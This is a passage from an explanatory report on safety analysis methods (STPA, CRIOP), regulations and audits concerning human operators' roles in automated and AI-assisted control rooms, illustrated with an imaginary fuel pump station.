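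STPA treats such accidents as failures of control. A controller, which can be a person or a machine, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, its current picture of the process. For a human controller, this is close to situational awareness. Accidents often happen when that picture is wrong, according to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*. The Tupolev pilots, for example, wrongly believed that the reversers had deployed.

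### Restarting the pumps

Thomas (2020) divides STPA into four steps: defining the purpose of the analysis, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying the scenarios that could lead to a loss. At the imaginary pump station, the method is most useful for the restart after a leak alarm, because the earlier analysis covered only stopping.

The analysts begin with the losses the company wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. VTT, a Finnish research institute, describes a hazard as a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes a chemical reactor exercise that lists deaths from toxic exposure as a loss and the release of the toxic chemical as the hazard. Designers can do something about the release, but they can't control who is standing near the reactor.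 For the pump station, the losses might be an injury, a polluted river and a missed delivery. The hazards would be fuel escaping, a person working on equipment that can start, and a station that cannot pump.

Analysts restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "a pump must not start while anybody is working on it". They spend the rest of the analysis looking for ways the planned system could break that constraint.

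The control structure shows who commands whom and what each of them learns in return. Thomas (2024) places the human operator at the top, above the automated controllers and the physical equipment. He prefers this to splitting a system into ever smaller functions, which does not help anyone notice a function that is missing. The pump station's structure also needs the people outside the control room:

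| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Sets delivery times and the rules for stopping a delivery | Shift reports |
| Control room operator | Starts and stops the pumps, suspends the leak shutdown, requests a technician | Flow, pressure, alarms |
| Automatic controller | Runs the pumps and valves, shuts down if it detects a leak | Sensor readings |
| Maintenance supplier | Sends the technician | A telephone call when the technician leaves the site |
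| Technician | Isolates and repairs the pump | What the technician can see on site |

The table already shows that the operator can start a pump but gets no information about whether a technician is working on it.

Next, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it when safety requires it, somebody gives it when it is dangerous, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. Suppose starting the pumps makes the pressure swing enough to trip the leak shutdown, so the design lets the operator suspend the shutdown during a restart.

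| Problem | At the pump station | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The operator leaves the pumps off while fuel is still arriving at the storage tank | The tank overflows |
| Command dangerous | The operator starts a pump that a technician has opened | Fuel sprays over the technician |
| Wrong time | The operator starts the pumps before the outlet valve has opened | The pump overheats and its seal fails |
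| Wrong duration | The operator suspends the leak shutdown and does not switch it back on | The next leak does not stop the pumps |

The first row corrects an assumption made earlier in the project. Stopping the pumps is usually harmless, but not if the tank is still filling.

In the last step, the analysts ask why a sensible operator would do each of these things. Suppose a technician opens a pump at 2 a.m., finds that a part is missing and drives off to fetch it. The technician calls the supplier, whose office closes the job for the night. An hour later the operator calls to ask about the repair, hears that the job is closed, and starts the pump to finish a late delivery. This endangers the technician, who is by then back beside the pump, even though no equipment has failed and everyone has followed the plan.

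The analysts also need to consider commands that go wrong after the operator has given them correctly, for instance because the data link drops. From scenarios like these the team can write requirements:

- The technician locks off the pump's power and keeps the key until the pump is closed again.
- The operator's screen shows that the pump is locked.
- The maintenance contract obliges technicians to report to the control room as well as to the supplier.
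- The leak shutdown switches itself back on ten minutes after the operator suspends it.
- Incoming fuel stops automatically if the tank is nearly full and the pumps are off.

One of the five belongs in a contract, and a team that had diagrammed only the equipment would have missed it. The team can also trace every requirement back to a command and a hazard. According to *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* (2018), this traceability lets engineers change a design without redoing much of the earlier analysis. If the company later decided to keep an attendant during the day, the team could start with the commands the attendant would give or receive.

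### Starting from a few pages of prose

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA during early concept analysis, but a project may then have only a concept of operations written in ordinary language. Fleming (2015) developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for this stage in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, an MIT doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised. STECA turns the concept of operations into a model of who controls what. The analyst examines the model for hazards, paying attention to hierarchy, communication and coordination, and uses the results to write requirements and draft the system's architecture.

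Suppose the pump station's concept of operations contains the sentence "The control room will supervise the stations and arrange maintenance as required." Everyone on the project could agree with it, but drawing it as a control structure requires someone to decide whether the operator or the supplier judges that maintenance is required, and whether a technician on site may start a pump without asking the control room. If both the technician and the control room may start it, each needs a way of knowing what the other is doing, which the McCain's crew lacked.

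Fleming tested the method on a concept the FAA was developing, and Urano, in *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied it to drones in civil airspace. Both theses come from the university where the method originated. They are good evidence that a trained analyst can apply the method to a real concept, but weaker evidence that an ordinary project team would find the same hazards.

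### Is STPA better than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with fault trees, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, often involving software or situations in which nothing had failed. They say it also took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause.

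The blind comparisons are the most persuasive evidence because hindsight could not have helped the analysts. However, the handbook does not include the number of other scenarios STPA produced. A method that generates hundreds will probably include the right one, but a project team would still have to recognise it as important. The handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, where people who had tried the method and given up are unlikely to have spoken.

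Harkleroad (2013) reviewed an application of STPA for another MIT laboratory and reached a more modest conclusion. Harkleroad found that STPA supports qualitative analysis by identifying hazards and the unsafe commands that lead to them, and applies mainly to early concept development. It could also help ensure that later, quantitative studies cover the right hazards. On this view, STPA comes before the older methods and does not replace them.

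The Boeing 737 MAX supports that view. An analyst using STPA would have had to consider whether MCAS could push the nose down when the angle of attack was normal. But Indonesia's investigators concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would also have exposed the reliance on a single sensor, if Boeing had done one. STPA has a clearer advantage where no component is at fault, as in the pump station's restart.

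STPA can show that a late operator response would be dangerous, but it does not measure anything about the operator. The team still needs a timeline or a trial to find out how late responses are likely to be.

### CRIOP and the standards behind it

CRIOP was developed in 1990 to check how well offshore control rooms could handle a crisis. The 2025 edition also covers ships' bridges, crane cabins and remote control centres, and has an appendix on AI. Teams have used it on a remotely operated platform, a self-driving ferry in Stockholm and, at the concept stage, a fleet of driverless freight vehicles.

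Johnsen and colleagues designed CRIOP to review work that a project is already doing under a recognised design process. That process usually comes from ISO 11064 (control centres) or ISO 9241-210 (human-centred design of interactive systems). CRIOP takes its timetable from ISO 11064, which calls for checks on the results of analysis, conceptual design and detailed design. A CRIOP workshop is one way to carry out those checks. Johnsen and colleagues recommend holding workshops during conceptual design, during detailed design and after a year of operation.

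The principle that users take part throughout comes from both standards. Under ISO 9241-210, designers study the users and their circumstances, set requirements, produce a design, have users evaluate it, and repeat the cycle until it works. CRIOP's detailed questions draw on many other documents, including the parts of a roughly 700-page NRC guide that the developers considered most important.

The workshop can also come too early to answer many questions about screens or room layout, because they depend on a proposed design. Johnsen and colleagues tell teams to record these questions and assign someone to return to them. The general questions suit the concept stage well.

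### Question G1 and the other key questions

G1, the first question on the first checklist, is whether the team has defined the project well enough to be sure it is tackling the right problem and considering the best solutions. Johnsen and colleagues include their warning about too narrow a scope under this question. They suggest aids including Fitts's list, an operational design domain and the Double Diamond. The Double Diamond is a design process in which the team explores possible problems broadly before choosing one to solve, then does the same with solutions.

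If a pump station project covered only controllers, sensors and a data link, the team would have to answer "no" to G1 because they had not considered people or organisation. They would then have to explain the answer in writing and name someone to deal with it.

G1 is one of ten questions that Johnsen and colleagues recommend for a quick check. All ten can be put to the pump station:

| Subject | What the pump station team should be able to answer |
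|---|---|
| Project definition (G1) | Does the scope include who goes to the site at night? |
| Main risks (G4) | What has gone wrong at similar unattended stations? |
| Design process (G3) | Which attendants and operators will help with the design, and from when? |
| Task analysis (G7) | Has anyone timed the response to a leak? |
| Responsibilities (J1) | May the supplier's technician restart a pump? |
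| Situational awareness (C3) | Can the operator see the state of every station at a glance? |
| Alarms (C9) | Which alarms will appear when a pump trips, and which of them matter? |
| Communication (C1) | How does the operator reach the technician if the data link fails? |
| Testing (G10) | Will operators test the backup system as well as the main one? |
| Training (T1) | How often will operators practise a restart after a leak? |

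The complete set has 236 questions in seven checklists on general matters, control and safety systems, job organisation, layout, working environment, procedures, and training. The 2025 edition added about 20 questions. One of them, G13, is about control rooms that run several facilities and closely fits the pump station. It covers disturbances at two sites at once, confusion between sites that work differently, operators who have never seen the equipment, and the isolation of working alone.

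One weakness of the checklists is that a team can answer "yes" when it has only planned an activity. The developers worded every question so that "yes" is the right answer, so a project could pass G7 with a task analysis that is scheduled but not yet done. Teams are supposed to write such plans in the comments column, so a careful reviewer should read that column before counting the answers.

The workshop's scope can also be too narrow. Johnsen and colleagues acknowledge that people may be tempted to exclude awkward safety issues because of budgets. They want participants to agree in advance how to settle disputes and to document any safety problem that falls outside the scope.

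### Talking through a bad night

The checklists describe work as the project imagines it. In the scenario analysis, experienced operators test that description against a sequence of events. The team picks two to four scenarios that everyone accepts as possible and in which several safety barriers fail. Johnsen and colleagues advise making the scenarios uncomfortable, for instance by leaving the shift one operator short. At least one scenario should continue until the emergency organisation takes over.

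The participants plot each scenario on a large sheet of paper, with a row for every person or piece of equipment and time running from left to right. They write the events on sticky notes and draw arrows from causes to effects. Each time the operator acts, they discuss whether the operator would notice the information, understand it and foresee what comes next. They have about 70 prompts, such as whether two sources could contradict each other, or whether roles remain clear if a team member fails to turn up. They also consider what else the operator might plausibly have done.

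In one of the manual's examples, a pump trips because of vibration. Maintenance staff have removed a valve connected to the standby pump and covered the opening with a plate, but the outgoing shift has not passed this on properly. The busy operator starts the standby pump, and oil leaks from the plate. The sequence resembles the start of the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The example could be adapted to the pump station almost unchanged, and it reveals much the same danger as the STPA of the restart.

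A neutral human factors specialist should lead the workshop, with another taking notes. The core group also includes two or three control room operators (at least one of them senior), an instrument engineer, a process engineer, and a human factors analyst from the operating company or its contractor. Specialists in safety, training or telecommunications join when their subjects come up.

The meetings typically take two to five days, and the whole analysis takes 10 to 30 workdays, including preparation and the report. That total probably leaves out most of the participants' time, since eight people in a four-day workshop spend 32 working days between them. Johnsen and colleagues allow 22 hours for the checklists, but their suggested agenda gives them only two days, which is too short to cover every question. They therefore tell teams to fill in the answers beforehand and discuss mainly the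 ones marked "no". They also suggest using large language models to select relevant questions and draft scenarios, as long as people check the results.

At the end, participants vote on which findings matter most. People are more likely to act on a list they helped to make, but the vote may not put the greatest danger first. In the manual's sample results, a desk that touches the operators' legs gets 20 votes and a flood of unnecessary alarms gets 10. In a sample based on the pump scenario, the team rates cramped alarm texts as highly important but gives a low rating to a lock that would stop anyone from starting a pump before checking the removed valve. These samples may only illustrate how to complete a form, but a project should still rank findings by their possible consequences before it counts votes.

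### Two gates before a project goes ahead

Once a team has found a hazard, it has to decide what to do about it. CRIOP uses the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures by how effective they tend to be:

1. Elimination removes the hazard altogether.
2. Substitution replaces something dangerous with something safer.
3. Engineering controls reduce the risk through equipment and design.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, for example through training and procedures.
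5. Personal protective equipment limits the harm to the person.

The hierarchy works best at the concept stage, when the first two options are still open. Johnsen and colleagues argue that in the Deepwater Horizon blowout, for example, the company could have eliminated the risk by not drilling in a field known for its high pressure and fragile rock. Although this is easier to recommend in hindsight, only someone reviewing the concept could have proposed it.

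A company could apply the hierarchy by refusing to approve a concept that relies on an operator's response until the team records why it cannot remove the hazard or protect against it automatically. At the pump station, the team would have to justify relying on the operator to call a technician instead of fitting a lock that would keep the pump from starting.

The categories need to be applied carefully when people supervise machines. Johnsen and colleagues count remote operation as elimination because it takes people away from danger, but it does this only for the attendant, not for the visiting technician. They also define engineering controls as measures that work independently of human action, yet they include alarms and displays. An alarm reduces the risk only if somebody responds, so it is safer to treat it as an administrative control when approving a concept.

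The other gate compares the maturity of the technology with the readiness of the people who will use it. Engineers have long rated technology on a scale from 1, an initial idea, to 9, full operational use. The American standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021 adds a matching scale of human readiness levels, from basic awareness of human factors at level 1 to proven performance in operation at level 9. *Bakgrunn og resultater fra MAS prosjektet* (Johnsen, Aminoff and colleagues, 2025), the Norwegian report on the project that updated CRIOP, found that the two kinds of readiness were poorly coordinated. It recommends that projects raise both in parallel. Otherwise, a company may introduce a system before its staff can use it safely.

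A company could keep the technology from moving more than one level ahead of the people. Uber would have had trouble meeting this rule when it switched to one operator per car, because its cars were already on public roads and investigators described no trial of the new job.

The levels are ranks, not measurements, so a 6 on one scale is not exactly equivalent to a 6 on the other. A single number can also obscure a gap in testing. For example, the pump station's operators might have tested the displays thoroughly but never practised a restart with the maintenance supplier. A manager at the gate should therefore ask for the evidence behind the number, including who took part in the tests and which failures they faced.

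### What each method would miss

The evidence for CRIOP comes largely from the people who develop and use it. They revised it after reviewing research and accident reports, interviewing experts and holding workshops, and they list many installations where companies have applied it. A Norwegian industry standard recommended it as early as 1997. The energy company Equinor, which helped pay for the work, regards the new edition as an important result. This record shows that practitioners find CRIOP useful enough to keep using, but not that control rooms reviewed with it have fewer accidents. The manual includes a graph of falling accident rates on offshore supply ships, but the improvement followed a separate programme in which captains, managers and regulators worked together.

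STPA and CRIOP have different limits. An STPA covers only the controllers that the analysts include, so the pump station's analysis would have missed the danger to the technician if it had left out the maintenance supplier. It also gives little information about noise, fatigue, boredom or a badly placed telephone. CRIOP covers all of these, but its results depend on who attends and which few scenarios they choose. Johnsen and colleagues intend the scenario analysis to test how well operators could cope when safety barriers fail, not to find events that a HAZOP has overlooked, so the team needs a separate hazard analysis first.

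With hindsight, each method might have helped in one of the earlier accidents. On the McCain, an STPA would have had to cover the command that transfers steering to another console, including the case where the helmsman does not know about the transfer. In London, a CRIOP workshop would have brought ambulance crews and designers together, if the crews' unions had agreed to take part.

A project that has the resources for both methods should probably begin with STPA and take the worst scenarios it finds to the CRIOP workshop. The pump station's analysts can work out at a desk that a technician needs a lock on the pump, but it may take a technician to point out that the locks freeze in winter and that people leave the key in them.

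## What do laws and regulators require to be defined, and do companies comply?

A project team can skip task analysis, STPA and CRIOP unless a regulator or customer requires something similar. Few laws name a method, but most require a company to define what people will do and show that they can do it. The laws differ in who must write this down and how early.

| Regime | Required content | Author | Timing |
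|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Concept of operations, function allocation, staffing plan | Company applying for a licence | Before the regulator grants the licence |
| Norwegian offshore installations | Minimum staffing and skills, workload, tests for new technology | Company responsible for the activity | During planning, and again after significant changes |
| Driverless vehicles in Germany | Area of operation, and arrangements for a human supervisor whose duties the law sets | Manufacturer and operating company | Before the vehicles enter service |
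| Driverless vehicles in Britain | How a licensed company will oversee journeys | Developer and operating company | Before the service starts |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Intended purpose and oversight measures, then the people who carry them out | Provider, then deployer | Before sale, then during use |

### Nuclear plants and driverless cars

The NRC reviews a nuclear plant's human factors programme under twelve headings, set out in a guide called NUREG-0711. Under the guide, function allocation comes before task analysis, and both feed into staffing, displays, procedures and training. The guide is for the NRC's own reviewers, so applicants may propose another approach. For conventional plants, the regulations themselves set a minimum number of licensed operators, based on how many reactors and control rooms the site has.

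Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rule for advanced reactors, requires applicants to justify a staffing number instead. Under the version proposed in October 2024, an applicant must submit a concept of operations that covers the roles of people and automation in normal running, emergencies and maintenance. It must also show how it allocated functions and support its staffing plan with human factors analyses. This comes closer than any of the other regimes to requiring a full definition of the operator's role. But the NRC checks this when the company applies. Much of the design may be settled by then, and the company could write its concept of operations to fit it.

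Since 2021, Germany's road traffic law has required every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can switch off the automated driving and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. The vehicle must supply the information needed to judge the manoeuvre and reach a safe state by itself if it cannot continue. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch the road all the time, unlike Uber's test operators. But the law doesn't limit the number of vehicles per supervisor, so the operating company still has to work out how many people it needs when the traffic lights fail.

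Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company answerable for how an automated vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, a licensed operating company must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. The Act leaves the detailed duties to later regulations, which will determine how precisely an applicant must define its remote operators' work. The government has been aiming to have the whole scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

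### Norway's offshore rules

Norway's petroleum safety regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), mostly tells companies what they must achieve and lets them choose how. Havtil's *§ 14 Manning and competence* requires a company to set minimum staffing and skills for functions where a mistake could have serious consequences. The company may not give one person incompatible tasks, such as two jobs that would both need doing during an emergency. It must follow up on the assumptions behind its staffing and review the consequences of any change, including when it moves work onshore or renegotiates a contract. Under a rule like this, the imaginary pump station's owner would have had to review the consequences of abolishing the attendant's job before doing so.

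Havtil's *§ 18 Working environment analysis* also requires companies to analyse working conditions, including anything that could lead people into dangerous mistakes. The accompanying guideline calls for these analyses when companies plan or modify a facility, buy equipment, sign contracts or reorganise. It also says they should use the first part of ISO 11064 when they design and staff a control room. "Should" means a company may use another method if it can show that the result is as good. According to Johnsen and colleagues, the standard entered the Norwegian rules between 2000 and 2002.

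When a company automates something, a further Havtil rule, *§ 21 Human-machine interface and information presentation*, requires information systems to be adequate for critical situations as well as normal ones. Havtil also requires the company to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using new technology, and to demonstrate that the technology can meet the safety requirements. A known product used in a new way counts as new technology.

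The rules on staffing and working environment analysis have not changed since 2011, and in 2026 Havtil's *PDFs of regulations* still listed the January 2025 editions as current.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The main duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, which include hiring software and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The imaginary pump station might fall outside that category because it moves liquid fuel.

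A provider starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. This covers part of what a scope and an operational design domain would define. Article 14 then requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises what overseers need: to understand the system's capabilities and limits, to be able to detect problems, to have some protection against relying on the system too much, and to have a way to stop or change what it is doing. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

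Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

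The division is sensible, since a provider can't choose its customers' staff and a deployer usually can't redesign the software. But some questions can only be answered with information from both. Suppose a provider sells software that reads pressures in a gas network and recommends when to close a valve. Its instructions require a trained operator to check each recommendation, which took four minutes in the provider's tests. A gas company gives the job to a control room operator with two days' training and full authority to reject the advice. On an ordinary day the software makes three recommendations an hour, which take 12 minutes to check. In a cold spell it makes 20 an hour, which would take 80 minutes to check.

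The provider could not know what else the operator would be doing, and the gas company did not know that cold weather would multiply the number of recommendations. Each could produce documents that appear to satisfy the article that applies to it, even though nobody had established whether one person could do the job.

The Act offers limited help with this. It requires the provider to consider what training the deployer's staff can be expected to have, but the provider may never meet those staff and is making an assumption about them, as Boeing did about airline pilots. The Act specifies how many people must be involved only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no minimum for how much time overseers must be given to respond. Saghafian and colleagues cite a finding that people in automated vehicles often need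 about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over, so a stop button may be useless to someone who gets ten seconds' warning. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of fundamental rights before they start using a system, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure such as the gas network.

A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time and colleagues. The two companies could avoid this uncertainty by exchanging figures before they sign a contract. The provider would state how often the system needs attention, in bad conditions as well as normal ones, and how long each check takes. The deployer would state how many people will be on duty and what other work they have. They would repeat the calculation if the software or staffing changed.

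### What Norway's regulator found in control rooms

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so nobody can measure compliance with them. Norway's offshore rules have been in force long enough to test compliance with them, and the regulator has checked nearly all the control rooms they cover.

In 2021 the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil) asked for documents and 18 months of alarm data from 54 control rooms, 47 offshore and seven at onshore plants. It left out only sites that were about to close, had just started up or were undergoing major modifications. Its report, *Ansvar, kompetanse og vedlikehold av alarmhåndteringssystemer i kontrollrom* (2022), gives the results as percentages. Calculated from those, 12 control rooms met their company's own alarm targets, 13 exceeded them slightly, 21 exceeded them substantially, and eight had gaps in their data.

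The targets were mostly laxer than the published guidance. EEMUA 191 suggests a limit of ten alarms that stay active for more than 24 hours, and the international standard IEC 62682 suggests five. Companies' limits typically allowed 20 such alarms at one priority level and 100 at another. The regulator saw no local analysis justifying the difference.

Some sites received more than 500 alarms in ten minutes during an upset. The recommended limit is fewer than ten, but this is hard to meet anywhere. In a survey reported in EEMUA's own guide, only two of 37 operator consoles met it.

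More than 60 per cent of the companies had not analysed their operators' total workload, including the demands on attention and perception. Many of the analyses that did exist dated from when the company set up the control room, up to 12 years earlier. Companies had since changed staffing, tasks, room layouts and alarm loads without updating the analyses. Some planned to offer stress management courses to operators who faced too many alarms, but the regulator pointed out that a course would not reduce the number of alarms.

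Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, ran 33 of the 52 sites that the regulator names, so its practices strongly affect these figures. The regulator also mostly reviewed documents, and a control room with no written analysis may still have a manageable workload. The 60 per cent figure may count control rooms rather than companies, as the chart beside it does.

Even so, they give a rough idea of how often control rooms in ordinary operation lack a workload analysis, which the studies of accident causes could not show. The companies reported few incidents directly related to alarms, although operators sometimes overlooked alarms when many arrived at once.

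In its audit, the regulator also found that companies had paid more attention to their control rooms during design than during operation. Poor scoping therefore does not explain every problem, because in many cases companies had treated the original specification as permanent.

Petroleum Safety Authority Norway said in its annual report for 2022 that companies had improved their workload analyses after the audits. Embergsrud (2023), in *Erfaringer fra sektorvidt tilsyn med styring av alarmhåndtering og menneskelige faktorer*, also saw the industry moving in the right direction. But these are the regulator's own impressions, and at least one site from the 2021 audit still had problems. When Havtil audited the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon field in March 2026, it found inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems and an operator interface that Equinor had failed to update, according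 to the trade magazine Offshore.

### Who was responsible for the driller's workload?

In 2024 Havtil turned to drillers' cabins, where a driller and an assistant operate the machines on the drill floor. It had held a meeting the year before to explain what it would ask for. *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin* (Embergsrud, 2026) covers 42 cabins run by ten drilling contractors. Only about 24 per cent of the cabins could supply alarm data, and most contractors had set no targets for the number of alarms. Most had also adopted the supplier's technical specification, which left out the operational requirements, instead of writing their own alarm policy.

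Thirteen of the 42 cabins had a human factors analysis from the period of operation. Several companies had made major upgrades that increased automation, but they rarely assessed how the upgrades would affect the people in the cabin. After such an upgrade, a driller who used to control the process by hand might mainly supervise it and stand ready to intervene, the kind of role Bainbridge described.

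The drilling contractor usually owns, runs and maintains the equipment on a floating rig, but on a fixed platform it runs and maintains equipment that the oil company owns. In both cases, the contractor must keep the driller's workload acceptable and the oil company must check that it does.

| | Floating rigs | Fixed platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Cabins | 18 | 24 |
| Human factors analysis during design | All | Half |
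| System for following up alarms | Present on all, but mostly with shortcomings | Apparently missing |

Embergsrud found that no oil company had checked whether its contractors had a system for following up alarms. He concluded that the division of responsibility on the fixed platforms appeared unclear, which might explain why necessary work was not done. Another possible explanation is that some platforms were designed before such analyses were usual. The rules require analyses when equipment changes, however, so a platform's age does not excuse the lack of later ones.

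The AI Act's provider and deployer are in a similar position to the oil company and the contractor, except that the oil company has a legal duty to check on the contractor. The provider must monitor how its system performs after sale, but it has no general duty to check that the deployer's staff can keep up. If responsibilities became unclear on the platforms even with a duty to check, they could easily become unclear between a software company and its customers.

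### Automated drilling and AI

Havtil has found similar problems in newer technology. In 2024 Bergh and colleagues analysed the regulator's audits of automated well operations and concluded that there was "a lack of focus on human factors" in both development projects and operations (quoted in Johnsen and colleagues). In its 2022 annual report, the regulator had already written that training, changed roles and responsibilities, and user involvement needed more attention when companies adopt digital technology.

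In two recent cases, the regulator Havtil examined whether a company had shown that its automation was ready. Equinor used Novos, a system that automates drilling, on additional installations while still rating it only "ready for first use". Havtil considered this a serious breach, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning*, and gave the company until 1 June 2026 to show that Novos could meet the requirements. Havtil's *Var Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) records an order to Vår Energi in February 2026, two months after an audit. In both cases, Havtil acted on the company's preparation without waiting for an accident, although Equinor's system was already past the concept stage and in use.

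Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to companies, states that the existing rules apply to AI because they do not depend on the technology, and Havtil has not written separate ones. A safety system that must work independently of other systems must still do so after a company adds AI to it. Tests must cover normal operation, faults, accidents, and how people, the AI and the organisation work together. People who use AI in safety-related work must be able to monitor and control the operation at all times, which requires enough staff with the right skills. Havtil also wants companies to take a precautionary approach because little is known about how AI fails in this industry.

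This approach has the advantage that companies cannot wait for a new law before they define the operator's role, but they have to translate general duties into figures for a particular system. Havtil reports that the decision-makers it meets often know little about how the rules apply to AI. In *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, it is particularly concerned about systems built by specialists who do not know enough about major accidents.

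Bergh reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety* that Havtil has observed companies assuming people will always intervene if the AI fails. Her example is a system that detects and automatically responds to a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid into the well that can lead to a blowout. The system might not recognise an unusual case if its training data contained too few of them. A company that relies on the driller as the backup would then have to explain how the driller could notice a kick that the software had missed. It would also need to know how busy the driller already was, but about three-quarters of the cabins in Havtil's audit had no alarm data to help show this.

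## What has to be specified for AI models and AI agents?

Before a driller can back up AI software that detects kicks, someone has to work out which kicks the software is likely to miss. With conventional automation, an engineer can often do this by reading the program. An AI model learns its behaviour from examples, so the company has to test it to find its weak points, which may change when the supplier updates the model.

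### When nobody wrote the rules

Suppose the imaginary pump station first detects leaks with a written rule that stops the pumps if the flow out of the pipe stays 3 per cent below the flow in for 30 seconds. An operator who knows the rule can predict that it will miss a smaller leak. The company then replaces the rule with a model trained on two years of sensor readings. The model finds smaller leaks by combining several sensors, but nobody can tell the operator exactly what it will miss.

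Testing has to fill that gap, which is difficult when the event is rare. To be 95 per cent confident that the model misses fewer than one leak in 100, the company would have to test it on about 300 leaks without a miss. A small pump station may have had three leaks in its history, so the company has to simulate the rest, and the result depends on how closely the simulated leaks resemble real ones.

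The model may also perform worse in conditions missing from its training data. If the company trained it on data from pumping diesel and starts pumping petrol, the model will keep producing answers, perhaps with no sign that they have become less reliable. The operational design domain therefore has to specify the conditions covered by the training data as well as the equipment.

Updates create a further problem. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, point out that user testing of a rule-based system could end when the system was ready for use. That point is much harder to identify when developers keep retraining the system, so Vatn and Myklebust want AI specialists and users to work together throughout its life. A company can reduce the problem by freezing its model and assessing each new version as a change, but if it rents the model, it may not control when the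 supplier withdraws the old version. Even an update that improves average accuracy can make the operator's job harder. An operator who has learned to watch for slow leaks on cold nights, because the old version missed them, may not know that the new version misses leaks during restarts instead.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed function to allocate. The same model could summarise the shift log, write a maintenance order or advise the operator to close a valve. If the company buys "an AI assistant for the control room" without choosing among these functions, its operators will choose by what they type.

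### Methods that start with scoping

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a process called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages: assurance scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. At each stage, the team collects evidence and writes an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. In the scoping stage, the team starts with the safety requirements for the whole system, describes the operating environment, and decides which requirements the model must meet.

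At the pump station, the outlet valve must close within six minutes of a large leak starting. The team could require the model to detect such a leak within one minute, which leaves five for everything else. The team also has to decide how often the model may fail, which depends on the operator. AMLAS tells teams to account for people who act as a fallback and for human factors problems such as automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system suggests.

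Suppose the company can tolerate missing one large leak in 200. If it assumes that the operator will catch three-quarters of the leaks the model misses, it can allow the model to miss one in 50. If the operator catches only one in ten, the model and operator together will miss about one leak in 56, more than three times the limit. Boeing made a similar mistake when it let an assumption about pilots determine how reliable MCAS had to be. The operator may well do worse than the company assumes, because a leak that barely affects the sensor readings is hard for both the model and a person to detect.

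AMLAS suits a model with one defined job. A team could hardly complete the first stage for a general assistant, because the team could not say which safety requirements apply to a model that might do anything. Failing to complete the stage would at least show the team that it had not finished scoping.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which groups an organisation's activities under govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", the organisation records the system's purpose, setting, users and specific tasks. It also documents the system's knowledge limits, how people will use and oversee its output, and how proficient they need to be. This should give it enough information to decide initially whether to go ahead. The framework works for a general-purpose model because the organisation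 has to name the tasks. However, it sets no thresholds, so, like the AI Act, it leaves open whether operators have enough time.

Appendix C of the CRIOP manual is closest to the operator's daily work. Barry Kirwan wrote the appendix, adapting its 50 questions mainly from aviation research. One asks whether the team allocated tasks according to the strengths of people and AI or just gave people whatever tasks remained. Others ask whether simulations have shown that the workload is acceptable when the AI shuts down unexpectedly, whether enough staff are available to work without it, and whether the AI may act alone if the operator does not respond in time to an urgent hazard.

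The specification also has to state whether at least one display shows the system's condition from inputs the AI has not filtered. At the pump station, the model might remove what it classifies as sensor noise before the readings reach the screen. An operator who used that screen to check whether the model had missed a leak would be checking it against readings it had already filtered.

The appendix also includes a question about how training will prevent the loss of critical skills, for instance by switching the AI off periodically. As medical evidence that skills can be lost, Vatn and Myklebust cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. After doctors there began using AI in some colonoscopies, the share of their colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so something else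 may have contributed to the fall.

Johnsen and colleagues call this guidance preliminary and recommend reviewing it within a year or two. Its advice to keep large language models out of safety-critical tasks needs better support than the appendix gives it. The appendix is wrong that the EU's AI Act bans such uses, and its statement that these models cannot reason is out of date. A stronger reason for the advice is that the models sometimes invent facts or omit key details, and a busy operator may not notice a mistake in a fluent answer.

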